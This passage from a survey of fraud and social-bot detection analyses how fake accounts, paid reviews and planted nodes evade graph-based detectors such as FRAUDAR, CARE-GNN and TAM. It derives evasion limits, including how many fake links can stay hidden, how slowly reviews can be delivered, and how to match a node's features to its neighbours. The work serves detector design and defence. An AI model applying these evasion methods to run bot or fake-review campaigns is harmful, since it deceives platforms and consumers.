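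There is little field evidence on what such accounts do. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) notes that few collections of AI-generated text cover social media, and that most consist of text researchers generated themselves. The exception it describes is Fox8-23, which Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer gathered from active Twitter accounts. They identified the bots by messages that revealed an AI had written them. Fox8-23 shows that AI-run accounts were operating on Twitter, but it can't show how common they are or how well they hide. It has a stronger form of the bias in the Renren data, because accounts whose operators filtered out such messages would not be in it.

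Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, asked what a detector can still use when text no longer helps. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots, a classifier that used only an account's profile and history reached an AUROC of 0.977. The history included the account's age, its follower and post counts, and whether Twitter had verified it. A classifier that used the text of a post and the profile description reached 0.830. Katyal then altered the bots' posts to resemble human ones in their use of links, hashtags and capitals, which lowered the text classifier's AUROC from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts held back for this test. A harsher change, made directly to the measurements, lowered it to 0.466, while the history classifier's AUROC stayed the same throughout.

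The rewriting couldn't have changed the classifier's result, because the classifier didn't use the text. The test can still show how well history separates bots from people, but the sample makes that look easier than it is. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and only 1% of the bots, at a time when verification was mainly for prominent people, so the classifier partly learned to tell celebrities from spammers. The rewriting also followed fixed rules and didn't use a language model, and the accounts came from an older collection.

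History is harder to fake than text. An attacker can't change the date an account joined, and needs other accounts to follow it. But an attacker can buy old accounts, or create new ones and let them age, and Katyal acknowledges that "sleeper" bots would defeat the age features.

Heeb and colleagues conclude that network structure is the most reliable evidence left. They trained a graph neural network to learn which neighbours to give more weight, and it outperformed older structural detectors when there were many attack edges. However, most of their tests joined a tightly knit Sybil region to an honest one, a pattern that Renren's Sybils mostly lacked.

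Language models might also change how people respond to friend requests. Renren's acceptance rate was a good signal because most people turned down a stranger with an attractive photo. A stranger who can hold a friendly conversation about a shared school or hobby may do better. If such accounts raised their acceptance rate among honest users from 26% to 50%, they would reach the published threshold without linking to other Sybils. Better mimicry would then also increase their reach, to 50 honest friends per 100 requests instead of 18. Their friends would still be strangers to one another, so a low clustering coefficient could expose them. To raise it, an account would have to befriend whole circles of people who already know each other, any of whom might ask the others how they met the newcomer.

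## The FRAUDAR limit on hidden fake followers and reviews

Renren's spammers befriended strangers to advertise to them. Other fraudsters sell links, such as follows and reviews. A politician buys Twitter followers, or a restaurant buys good reviews, and the seller delivers them from accounts it controls. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) cites market studies that found a thousand Twitter followers cost between $20 and $100.

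Sellers of fake followers and reviews must leave them visible, because a follower or review is only worth buying if people can see it. But the sellers can disguise them by adding other links. A fake account that also follows famous singers looks more like a normal fan, and following a singer is free and needs nobody's consent. Fraud-detection researchers call these extra links camouflage.

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives an upper limit on how many paid links a seller could hide this way if it knew the whole network and exactly how the detector worked. This limit can be useful even if the monitor never identifies every fake account. Robust methods for distributed training similarly limit the damage from bad workers.

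Many earlier detectors looked for fraud only in a network's 50 or 100 strongest patterns (the largest singular values of its table of links). In *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014) calculated how large an attack could go undetected this way. If $s$ accounts all follow the same $c$ customers, they form a pattern of strength $\sqrt{sc}$. The fiftieth strongest pattern on Twitter had a strength of about 960, so 960 accounts could all follow the same 960 customers and stay out of the top 50. On Amazon, a seller could add 140 reviews to each of 140 products, when the average product had 12.5.

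### Scoring a block

FRAUDAR works on a network with two sides. On one side are the accounts, and on the other are their targets, such as products or people to follow. A block $S$ is any set of accounts and targets. Its score is

$$g(S)=\frac{f(S)}{|S|},$$

where $f(S)$ is the total weight of the links between members of the block and $|S|$ is the number of members. An operator can also add points to $f$ for members that look suspicious for other reasons, but the results below don't use this option.

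Suppose for now that every link has a weight of 1. If 50 accounts all review the same 50 products, the block has 2,500 links and 100 members, so its score is 2,500 / 100 = 25. One account that reviews one product scores 0.5. Density, the share of possible links that exist, would be 100% in both cases, so it couldn't be used to distinguish a large fraud from a single review. The total number of links wouldn't work either, since it is always highest for the entire network.

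FRAUDAR can't check every possible block because there are too many, so it starts with the entire network and repeatedly removes the member whose links to the remaining members have the smallest total weight. It records the score after each removal and returns the block that scored highest. Each removal changes only the totals of the removed member's neighbours, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of links.

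This shortcut can miss the best block, but the block it returns always scores at least half as high as the best one. The proof adapts an argument by Moses Charikar from 2000. Let $S^*$ be the best block and $g^*$ its score.

1. Every member of $S^*$ has links inside $S^*$ with a total weight of at least $g^*$. If one had less, removing it would raise the average, and $S^*$ would not be the best block.
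2. Consider the moment just before FRAUDAR removes its first member of $S^*$. All of $S^*$ is still there, so this member's links still weigh at least $g^*$.
3. FRAUDAR always removes the member with the lowest total, so at that moment every remaining member has links that weigh at least $g^*$.
4. Adding up these totals counts each link twice, once from each end. The links of the remaining block therefore weigh at least $g^*/2$ per member, which means that its score is at least $g^*/2$.

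### Why links to honest targets don't help

If all links had equal weight, the highest-scoring block would often consist of celebrities and their fans. FRAUDAR therefore gives less weight to links to popular targets. If a target has $d$ links, each has a weight of $1/\log(d+5)$. A product with 100 reviews, all from inside the block, then looks more suspicious than one with 1,000 reviews, 100 of them from inside the block.

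This weighting also prevents camouflage from lowering the fraudulent block's score. The block consists of the fake accounts and their paying customers. A camouflage link runs from a fake account to an honest target outside the block, so it adds neither a member nor an internal link. It also doesn't change the weights of the internal links, because those depend only on how many links each customer has. The numerator and denominator of $g$ therefore stay the same, however many celebrities the fake accounts follow. For the same reason, using hijacked accounts doesn't lower the score, even though they carry their real owners' history.

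Weighting links by the account's total number of links would fail, because fake accounts could lower the weight of their paid links by adding others. Suppose each fake account has 20 paid links, each with a weight of $1/\log(20+5)$, or 0.31. If every fake account then follows 1,000 celebrities, the weight of each paid link drops to $1/\log(1{,}020+5)$, or 0.14. The block's score falls by more than half, at almost no cost to the seller.

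The difference is who controls the number in the formula, as with acceptance rates on Renren. A fake account can follow any number of people, but the seller can make a customer's links count for less only by raising the customer's follower total, which means attracting honest followers or paying for more fake ones.

### How many paid links can stay hidden

Suppose the seller has $m_0$ accounts and $n_0$ customers, and paid links make up at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's links. Let $g$ be the score of the block that FRAUDAR returns, and let $c$ be the small constant in the weights, which Hooi and colleagues set to 5. The number of paid links that can escape detection is then at most

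$$2(m_0+n_0)\,g\,\log\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\lambda}+c\right).$$

The formula follows from the factor-of-two guarantee, which means that no block in the network can score more than $2g$. The paid links therefore have a total weight of at most $2g(m_0+n_0)$. Each customer has at most $m_0$ paid links, one per fake account, and therefore at most $m_0/\lambda$ links in total. This means each paid link has a weight of at least $1/\log(m_0/\lambda+c)$. Dividing the maximum total weight by the minimum weight per link gives the maximum number of paid links.

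Hooi and colleagues applied the formula to TripAdvisor with 50 fake accounts and $\lambda=0.5$. They reported that a fraudulent block with 100 to 1,000 products would need a density below 2% to avoid detection. With 500 products, the 50 accounts have 25,000 possible links, so the seller is limited to fewer than 500 fake reviews, or less than one per product on average.

That figure seems too strict. The TripAdvisor data contain about 90,000 reviews of 2,000 products by 82,000 users. Since FRAUDAR starts from the whole network, the score it returns can't be lower than the whole network's. If every product had 45 reviews, the whole network would score about 0.27, and the formula would allow about 1,400 hidden links, a density of 5.6%. In practice some products get more reviews than others, which lowers this estimate, but it would fall to 500 only if a typical review belonged to a product with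 more than 50,000 reviews. Hooi and colleagues also say that a block with a density of around 5% would stand out strongly on TripAdvisor, which fits the formula better than it fits the stricter figure.

A popular restaurant might buy only a few reviews, which would make $\lambda$ small, but the limit rises slowly as $\lambda$ falls because $\lambda$ appears inside a logarithm. If paid links are only 5% of each customer's total instead of 50%, the limit for 50 accounts rises by about half.

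The densest honest block matters more, because it sets a minimum for $g$. Of the four networks that Hooi and colleagues examined, fraud was easiest to detect on TripAdvisor and hardest on Amazon, even though Amazon was not the densest overall. Fraud can stay hidden if it is much sparser than the densest honest block.

Detection here also means only that FRAUDAR returns at least one fraudster, which the 2017 version of the work proves will happen if the best all-fraud block scores more than twice as high as the best all-honest block. The same version shows that FRAUDAR returns an entirely honest block, such as a fan club, if the highest coreness among fraudsters is less than half the highest among honest members. A member's coreness is the largest number $r$ for which it belongs to some group where every member's links to the group have a total weight of at least $r$.

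A seller could try to exploit this with a decoy, a very dense block of cheap accounts that it expects to lose. The decoy raises $g$, which loosens the limit for everything else. The operator can delete the decoy and run FRAUDAR again, but has to keep doing so for as long as the seller keeps making decoys.

### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 customers in an Amazon review network with 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They tested the attack with no camouflage, with camouflage links to random products, with camouflage links mostly to popular products, and with hijacked accounts. In the two versions with camouflage links, each fake account had about as many of these as paid links.

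The F-measure, used here to measure accuracy, is high only if most flagged accounts are fake and most fake accounts are flagged. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 on all four attacks whenever the fraudulent block's density was at least 0.04. SpokEn, an older detector of the kind that Shah and colleagues criticised, reached at most 0.9, and only when there was no camouflage and the density was above 0.06.

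Camouflage aimed at popular products made the sparser attacks easier to catch. So many fake accounts linked to the same few bestsellers that the accounts and the bestsellers together formed a dense block. FRAUDAR also flagged the bestsellers, but there weren't many of them.

The test network was very sparse, which helped FRAUDAR. Its users had written 1.2 reviews each on average, while each fake account had eight paid links at a density of 0.04. The result confirms that camouflage doesn't work against FRAUDAR, but it is little evidence of how FRAUDAR would perform in a network with busy honest communities.

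The researchers also ran FRAUDAR on real Twitter data from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts with a density of 68%, or almost 12 million links. To check this result, they drew 125 accounts at random from each side and mixed them with two control groups of 100 accounts from outside the block, one random and one with similar follower counts. The labellers didn't know which group an account came from, and they looked only at profiles and tweets, which FRAUDAR had not used.

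| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followed accounts in the block | 40% |
| Controls with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random controls | 12% |

Many accounts in the block had also tweeted advertisements for TweepMe and TweeterGetter, two services that sell followers. Among accounts whose tweets were still available, 62% of the followers and 42% of the followed accounts had done so, while such tweets were very rare in the control groups. Twitter had left many of these accounts alone for seven years.

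This is good evidence that the block was built on bought followers, though the labellers found nothing wrong with 43% of the followers or 60% of the accounts they followed. It is weak evidence about mimicry, because a seller who knew about FRAUDAR would not have built a block with a density of 68%.

### Buying more accounts

Since camouflage doesn't help, a careful seller has to spread its paid links over more accounts. In *HoloScope*, Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2017) show that if every customer orders 200 ratings and the seller has $a$ accounts, the density of the block is $200/a$. The seller can therefore make the density as low as it likes by buying more accounts.

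Using the TripAdvisor estimate above, FRAUDAR's formula implies that 50 accounts could hide at most about 1,400 links to 500 products, or 28 per account. With 5,000 accounts, the limit is about 28,000 links, or fewer than six per account. A seller who buys 100 times as many accounts can therefore hide only about 20 times as many links.

Fake accounts may be cheap enough for that. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed just 20 customers. If each account followed only one customer, giving each customer 150,000 followers, the block would score at most 0.084. A single user following someone with no other followers scores 0.28, so FRAUDAR would never pick out the campaign.

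Honest communities can also hide fairly dense fraud. On the beer-review site BeerAdvocate, enthusiasts who have all reviewed the same popular beers form a dense core. Liu and colleagues planted attacks there in which 200 products each received 200 fake ratings, and varied the number of fake accounts. *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes*, a later account of the same work by Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos, includes FRAUDAR in its comparison and reports that the best older method using only links needed a density of 0.8 to catch the attack accurately. A seller could therefore evade all the older links-only methods by spreading the ratings across a little over 250 accounts.

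HoloScope, their own detector, caught the attack at a density of 0.125, which corresponds to 1,600 accounts. They argue that FRAUDAR's fixed weights discount suspicious links to a popular target as much as honest ones. HoloScope instead recalculates the weights as it narrows down its suspects, and gives a target more weight if a larger share of its links comes from them. At the setting they used, a target that gets half its links from suspects counts for about 18% as much as one that gets all its links from them. When HoloScope also used the times and star ratings of reviews, it still caught the attack at a density of 0.033, or 6,000 accounts.

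Ban and colleagues instead compared the customers with each other. Honest products rarely share many reviewers, but a seller that reuses its accounts gives its customers many of the same reviewers. If 100 fake accounts each review 30 of the same 50 products at random, any two of those products share about 43% of their combined fake reviewers. If the seller spreads the same number of reviews over 200 accounts, the overlap falls to about 18%, still far above normal. Camouflage links can't reduce the overlap, because they don't change who reviewed the customers.

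In a test on Amazon data with 200 planted accounts and 50 planted products, FraudTrap kept an F-measure of 0.97 when each account reviewed only a tenth of the customers, while FRAUDAR's accuracy had dropped sharply. But on three Yelp datasets with labels for fake reviews, FraudTrap's AUROC was at most 0.03 higher than FRAUDAR's. A seller can escape FraudTrap completely only by using each account for a single customer, as in the imagined version of the Weibo campaign. That is expensive because the seller can never resell an account's services.

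### Slowing the attack down

A seller also has to decide how quickly to deliver. Reviews that arrive in a rush make the daily count rise suddenly, then drop just as suddenly when the order is complete. Liu and colleagues calculated how slowly a seller has to work to avoid both.

Suppose a product's count per time bin of length $\Delta t$ normally rises no faster than $u$ and falls no faster than $v$. The fastest unremarkable way to add $N$ reviews is to let the count climb at rate $u$ to a single peak and then fall at rate $v$. On a graph of the counts this makes a triangle, and setting its area to match $N$ reviews gives the minimum time:

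$$\tau=\sqrt{2N\,\Delta t\left(\frac{1}{u}+\frac{1}{v}\right)}.$$

If daily review counts normally change by at most one from day to day, an order of 200 reviews takes at least 28 days and peaks at about 14 a day. An order of 800 takes 57 days.

This limit is much looser than the square-root law for covert signals, under which four times as many rounds allow only twice the total deviation. HoloScope's check concerns only how steeply the count changes, so twice the time allows four times as many reviews. The limit also applies to each product separately, so a seller with 500 customers can serve them all in the same month. Liu and colleagues tested HoloScope on planted ratings that surged suddenly, so their results don't show how well it catches a seller who adds reviews slowly.

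Slow delivery at least gives the operator time to act before the order is complete, if the detector runs often enough. *Spade* (2022) built FRAUDAR's score into a framework that detects fraud in real time as the network changes.

### Counting money instead of links

Under FRAUDAR's limit, two fake reviews of the same product count as equally harmful. *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead measures harm by the change in the product's revenue. The paper cites marketing research in which one extra star was associated with 5 to 9% more revenue. In that research, reviews from "elite" accounts, which Yelp recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews, also had more influence than others.

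A detector can catch most fake reviews and still do little to stop a spammer from shifting revenue. Human moderators can check only the most suspicious cases, so a spammer can keep them busy with crude fakes from new accounts while a few elite accounts post the reviews that shift revenue. Dou and colleagues found that the share of fake reviews a detector caught was only weakly related to how much revenue the spammer still shifted. They also tested five attacks and found that a spammer who knew the detector was FRAUDAR could choose the one that worked best against it.

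Their remedy, Nash-Detect, combines several detectors and trains the combination against a simulated spammer. The spammer keeps shifting towards the attacks that move the most revenue, and the defence keeps adjusting the weight it gives each detector to reduce that effect. The trained combination always did better than the worst case the spammer could produce by mixing those attacks. Unlike FRAUDAR's theorem, this result doesn't cover a spammer who invents a new kind of attack.

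## Fraudsters who blend in with their neighbours on Yelp and Amazon

FRAUDAR's basic version counts links and ignores the features of the accounts and reviews. A graph neural network (GNN) uses both links and features, but it averages each account's features with those of its neighbours, so a fraudster can hide by linking to honest accounts.

Suppose a detector gives every account a suspicion score based on its features and then averages that score with its neighbours' scores. A fraudster and its two fraudulent neighbours each score 0.9, so the fraudster's average is 0.9. If it then links to six honest accounts that score 0.1 each, its average falls to (3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1)/9, or about 0.37. If the detector flags averages above 0.5, the fraudster would also escape with four honest links, which would lower its average to about 0.44.

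The same links make the honest accounts look slightly worse. An honest account with nine honest neighbours has an average of 0.1, which rises to 0.17 when the fraudster links to it. A detector that ranks accounts would therefore still put the fraudster above its new neighbours. The fraudster would need 30 honest links to bring its average down to theirs.

A fraudster can blend in by connecting to many honest parties, for example by posting ordinary reviews. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this relation camouflage. In feature camouflage, the fraudster instead changes its own measured features. It may adjust its behaviour, add special characters to a fake review to evade a text filter, or have a language model write the review.

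### How alike fraudsters and their neighbours are

Dou and colleagues measured both kinds of camouflage in two datasets. One has 45,954 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants, of which 14.5% are fake according to Yelp's own filter. The other has 11,944 Amazon users who reviewed musical instruments, of whom 9.5% are labelled fraudulent. They treated each review or user as a node and linked nodes that had something in common. For each kind of link, they calculated how similar the linked nodes' features were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often a fraudulent node's neighbours were also fraudulent.

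| Dataset | What the linked nodes share | Feature similarity | Neighbours also fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Same author | 0.83 | 90% |
| Yelp | Same business, same month | 0.79 | 5% |
| Yelp | Same business, same star rating | 0.77 | 5% |
| Amazon | Reviewed the same product | 0.61 | 19% |
| Amazon | Gave the same rating within a week | 0.64 | 4% |
| Amazon | Similar review text | 0.71 | 3% |

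On Yelp, a fake review's links to other reviews by the same author nearly always lead to fakes, while its links to reviews from the same month nearly always lead to honest ones. Yet feature similarity differs by only 0.04 between the two kinds of link, so a detector can't choose reliable neighbours by comparing raw features.

These figures are weaker evidence that fraudsters camouflage themselves on purpose. The researchers created the links using their own rules, and a fake review of a busy restaurant automatically shares a month and a star rating with many honest ones. The disguise may have taken no extra effort, as with the spammers on Renren.

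### CARE-GNN

Dou and colleagues designed a detector called CARE-GNN, which tries to ignore misleading neighbours. It has three parts.

The first is a measure of similarity that it learns from labelled examples. A small neural network predicts from a node's features how likely the node is to be fraudulent. The distance between two nodes is the difference between their predictions,

$$D(v,v')=|s(v)-s(v')|,$$

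where $s$ is the prediction. Two reviews can therefore count as similar even if they differ in length and wording, as long as those differences have nothing to do with fraud.

The second part discards the least similar neighbours. For each kind of link, CARE-GNN keeps the closest share $p$ of a node's neighbours, with $p$ starting at one half. After each pass through the training data, it compares the average distance to the kept neighbours with that of the previous pass. It raises $p$ by 0.02 if the distance has not increased, and lowers it by the same amount otherwise. It fixes $p$ once the increases and decreases over ten passes roughly cancel out. The calculation uses only known fraudsters, because honest nodes are plentiful and missing a fraudster does more harm.

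Finally, CARE-GNN averages the remaining neighbours separately for each kind of link, multiplies each average by the $p$ for that kind, and combines the results with the node's own features. A kind of link therefore has less influence if CARE-GNN discarded most of the neighbours it connects to the node.

In the earlier example, keeping only the closest quarter of the fraudster's eight neighbours would leave the two fraudulent ones and return its average to 0.9. But this works only if the fraudster's own features still look fraudulent. If feature camouflage lowers its own score to 0.3, its two closest neighbours are honest accounts, and keeping only those two gives an average of 0.17, compared with 0.30 without the filter. The filter therefore protects against relation camouflage alone, but can make detection worse when a fraudster also camouflages its features well.

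With 40% of the labels available for training, the detectors reached these AUROCs:

| Detector | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (ordinary GNN) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GraphSAGE (ordinary GNN) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GAT (ordinary GNN) | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| GraphConsis (filters neighbours by raw features) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The ordinary GNNs performed close to chance on Yelp, as the averaging example suggests when most of a fake review's neighbours are honest. CARE-GNN did much better, and still reached 0.71 on Yelp with only 5% of the labels. On Amazon, its learned similarity measure alone did about as well as the full network, so the neighbours added little.

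An AUROC of 0.76 is still modest, since a detector with that score can miss about 91% of fraudsters at a false-positive rate of 1%. The fraudsters in these datasets also didn't know about CARE-GNN, so they hadn't tried to evade it.

Discarding dissimilar neighbours can also remove good evidence. Kadam (2024), in *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a chargeback (a payment that a bank has reversed) two or three links away from a customer. The node with the chargeback may look nothing like the customer, so a similarity filter would remove it. Kadam's detector therefore also keeps a random sample of the dissimilar nodes.

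### Replacing features with honest averages

A more direct test of feature camouflage is to change the fraudsters' features and measure how much detection suffers. Qiao and Pang (2023), in *Truncated Affinity Maximization*, ran this test on TAM, a detector that needs no labels. TAM flags nodes with low average similarity to their neighbours, on the assumption that honest nodes resemble their neighbours more than fraudulent ones do. Before comparing nodes, it trains a GNN to make linked nodes look alike, and removes many of the links between very different nodes so that they don't distort the training.

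Qiao and Pang replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the attributes, chosen at random, with the average value among honest nodes. At 30%, TAM's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 on BlogCatalog, a social network, and from 0.71 to 0.68 on Amazon. On Yelp, where TAM was already close to guessing, it fell from 0.56 to 0.53. The BlogCatalog result is weak evidence about real fraudsters because that dataset's anomalies are artificial.

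Qiao and Pang conclude that TAM is robust to camouflage, but their test was much easier to pass than an adaptive one. A real fraudster would change the attributes that gave it away, rather than choosing attributes at random and leaving 70% of them alone. Averages are also a poor disguise because honest accounts vary, so an account that sits exactly at the average on many attributes is unusual.

More importantly, TAM compares a node with its own neighbours, so the fraudster should copy them and not the average honest account. For raw attributes, the best disguise has a simple formula. If a node has attributes $x$ and its $n$ neighbours have attributes $x_1,\dots,x_n$, their average similarity is

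$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{x\cdot x_j}{|x|\,|x_j|}=\frac{x}{|x|}\cdot u,\qquad u=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{x_j}{|x_j|}.$$

This is highest when $x$ points in the same direction as $u$. A fraudster who aligns $x$ with $u$ looks at least as normal as any honest account with the same neighbours could. Against the full version of TAM, the fraudster would also need a copy of the trained network or a good substitute, because TAM compares nodes only after the network has transformed their attributes.

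### Tests that vary the neighbourhood

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, tested one detector against several kinds of camouflage. From accounts without abuse reports, the detector learns how an account's features usually relate to the average features of its neighbours. It then measures how much better it can explain an account's features when it also uses the neighbours' average, and flags the account if the improvement is very small. The threshold is set to target a false-positive rate of 5%.

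The detector was first tested on simulated attackers added to a network of 153,477 Ethereum wallets and a network of 10,984 Reddit users. When attackers had honest features but random neighbourhoods, it caught 100% of them on Ethereum and 98% on Reddit. When attackers kept their fraudulent features and linked to the ten best-connected honest accounts, it caught 97% on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit. GAT, an ordinary GNN trained on labels, caught only 5% of this second group on Reddit.

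Each of these attackers used only one kind of camouflage. Accounts with both honest features and honest neighbourhoods almost always escaped, as expected, because their measurements didn't distinguish them from honest accounts. On Ethereum, accounts with fraudulent features and honest neighbourhoods escaped nearly as often, so the detector was relying almost entirely on whether an account's neighbourhood looked normal.

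That probably explains why linking to ten hubs worked so badly, since few honest wallets have a neighbourhood like that. When Bayram and Cordy moved the attackers' neighbourhoods towards the honest average, the detection rate on Ethereum fell below 50% a little past halfway, and to 4% when the neighbourhoods matched the average exactly. A fraudster who obtains ordinary links is therefore much harder to catch than one who links to hubs.

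Some real fraudsters already have such links. On Reddit, the detector caught only 11% of attackers whose neighbourhoods matched those of users Reddit had banned, compared with 88% to 100% in the simulated attacks, even though nobody had designed these neighbourhoods to evade it.

Bayram and Cordy also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker had full access to the detector and could adjust both its own features and its neighbours' average within a set limit. On Reddit, the AUROC fell to 0.42 under a tight limit and to 0.07 under the loosest, where the detector ranked nearly all the attackers as more normal than honest users. On Ethereum, it fell from 0.90 to 0.66 as the limit loosened. Most real attackers are weaker than this one because they can't set their neighbours' average directly.

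The detector's basic assumption failed on Yelp, where fake reviews resembled other reviews of the same business in the same month slightly more than honest reviews did (0.306 compared with 0.293). The detector caught 42% of attackers with honest features, while GraphSAGE, which was trained on labels, caught 63%. Bayram and Cordy suggest that fraud rings cause the resemblance by posting together. But Dou and colleagues found that only 5% of a fake review's same-business, same-month neighbours were fake, so most of the resemblance must be to honest reviews.

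### Fraudsters who write like honest users

Labels for confirmed fraud are scarce and expensive, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* notes, so much recent work tries to detect fraud without them. In *CAMERA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten label-free detectors on networks that include the text of posts or reviews, where fraudsters may write like honest users.

| Dataset | Best of nine existing detectors (AUROC) | CAMERA (AUROC) |
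|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Instagram | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Amazon video reviews | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Most of the existing detectors ran out of memory on the Yelp data, so the 0.49 is the best of only three.

One of the nine was HUGE, which Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had described a year earlier in *A Label-Free Heterophily-Guided Approach for Unsupervised Graph Fraud Detection*. It uses attributes to estimate how much each node differs from its neighbours. This helps little when fraudsters write like the people around them, and HUGE scored 0.44 on Instagram, worse than guessing.

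CAMERA checks how a node deviates from its neighbours, from typical text and from the average of the whole network. Another component weights these three deviations for each node. CAMERA also depends heavily on a language model to represent the text. Replacing this representation with simple word counts lowered its AUROC on Yelp from 0.62 to 0.40. Even the full version is far too unreliable to ban accounts automatically.

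### Fraud gangs

Fraudsters who work together can also change each other's neighbourhoods. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add new nodes to a network, such as extra reviews or insurance claims, to make their existing fraudulent nodes look honest. The simulated gangs could see the network and some of the labels but not the detector, so they used an ordinary graph neural network (GNN) of their own to plan the attack.

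The researchers tested CARE-GNN, PC-GNN (which also selects neighbours) and GAGA (which combines neighbours in groups). The table gives the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector classified as honest, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Yelp reviews | Fake news articles | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 30% → 56% | 48% → 88% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 59% → 94% | 56% → 89% | 16% → 20% |
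| GAGA | 28% → 30% | 22% → 41% | 16% → 27% |

Filtering neighbours one at a time gave little protection on the first two datasets. GAGA did better on them. Choi and colleagues suggest basing defences on how the whole neighbourhood divides into groups.

The attack used optimisation methods, similar to those used to mislead classifiers in general, to set its new nodes' features and links. Much simpler mimicry also worked against CARE-GNN. When the new nodes just copied the features of randomly chosen existing nodes, CARE-GNN missed 78% of the fake news articles, up from 48% before the attack. GAGA missed only 26%, up from 22%.

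The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate more for larger gangs. Choi and colleagues grouped the fake news gangs by how many articles belonged to each gang or were directly linked to it. In the smallest group, with up to ten articles, the attack raised the miss rate from 48% to 59%. In the largest, with more than 1,000, it raised the rate from 55% to 99%. Larger gangs could usually add more nodes, which probably accounts for part of this difference. A detector like FRAUDAR might catch the same gangs more easily if their members shared enough links to form a dense block.

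### Fraud that nobody has discovered

The Yelp data have the same labelling problem as the Renren and Facebook data, because any fake review that got past Yelp's filter counts as honest. For Amazon, Dou and colleagues counted users as fraudulent if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews said "helpful", and as honest if more than 80% did. This rule partly measures how useful a reviewer is, so a fraudster who writes helpful-looking reviews counts as honest.

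Labels taken from a site's own filter can make a better detector look worse. Suppose a site has 200 fake reviews and its filter has found 100 of them. If a new detector finds all 200 and flags nothing else, half of its flags will be counted as errors, while a detector that copies the old filter will get a perfect score.

The errors also affect what a detector learns. If nobody ever records an honest node as fraudulent, then for a node with features $x$,

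$$P(\text{recorded as fraud}\mid x)=P(\text{fraud}\mid x)\,\bigl(1-\gamma(x)\bigr),$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is the chance that fraud of this kind stays hidden. If $\gamma$ is the same for every kind of fraud, all scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. But mimicry raises $\gamma$ for the fraudsters who are good at it. Suppose half of the accounts with one pattern of behaviour are fraudulent and investigators miss 20% of those, while 80% of the accounts with a second pattern are fraudulent and investigators miss 90%. A detector trained on the records would score the first pattern 0.40 and the second 0.08, so it would learn to trust the more dangerous accounts.

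In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used records from 2003 to 2020 to measure how long fraud stayed hidden among companies listed on Chinese stock markets. Regulators discovered only 30% of the known frauds in the year they happened. On the main market, half went undiscovered for at least two years, and the longest delay was 16 years.

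Their detector estimates $\gamma$ for each company from its finances and its connections to other companies, and corrects its training accordingly. To test it, they counted a company's record for a given year as honest only if at least eight years had passed without anyone discovering fraud in it. The correction raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.78 on the main market, and by 0.02 or less on two smaller ones.

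They chose eight years because only 2.2% of the known frauds had taken longer to discover. But this figure excludes frauds that nobody has discovered, so it can't show how common those are. The test may also be too easy because its honest examples are all at least eight years old, while its frauds can be recent. A detector could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the period a record comes from.

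Detectors that need no fraud labels have a similar problem, because they still need examples of normal behaviour. Bayram and Cordy tested this by adding known fraudsters to the accounts their detector treated as honest. When fraudsters made up 10% of this group, the detector's catch rate for hub-linking attackers fell from 81% to 39% on Ethereum but hardly changed on Reddit. The overall AUROC on Ethereum stayed at 0.99, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have missed the drop.

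## Planted nodes that resemble their neighbours in tests of graph neural networks

The fraudsters on Yelp and Amazon tried to stop a GNN from recognising them. An attacker can also plant nodes in a network to make the GNN misclassify other nodes, as the simulated fraud gangs did. Researchers have mostly studied this attack on public test networks, where the nodes are scientific papers, products or posts and the GNN classifies each one by category. The planted node is the corrupted agent, and its hidden aim is to change how the GNN classifies its neighbours.

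Suppose a GNN gives every node a score, averages it with the neighbours' scores, and puts the node in category A if the average is positive and in B if it is negative. A target and its four neighbours all score 1. One planted neighbour with a score of −6 lowers the target's average to −0.17, which moves the target from A to B. If the attacker keeps the planted nodes' scores within an honest range of −1 to 1, it needs six planted nodes. If their scores go no lower than −0.5, it needs eleven.

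When nodes have many features, a planted node can resemble its neighbour while losing much less of its effect on the GNN. Suppose each node has 100 features that are either 1 or −1, and a planted node matches its neighbour on 95 of them. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical nodes and −1 for opposite ones, is (95 − 5)/100, or 0.9. But the five features that differ may be the ones the GNN relies on most.

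### An early rule about the number of links

Nettack, the first well-known attack of this kind, changed a few links and features of existing nodes rather than planting new ones. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) wanted these changes to go unnoticed. An unnoticeable change is harder to define for a network than for a picture, because nobody can judge a large network by eye.

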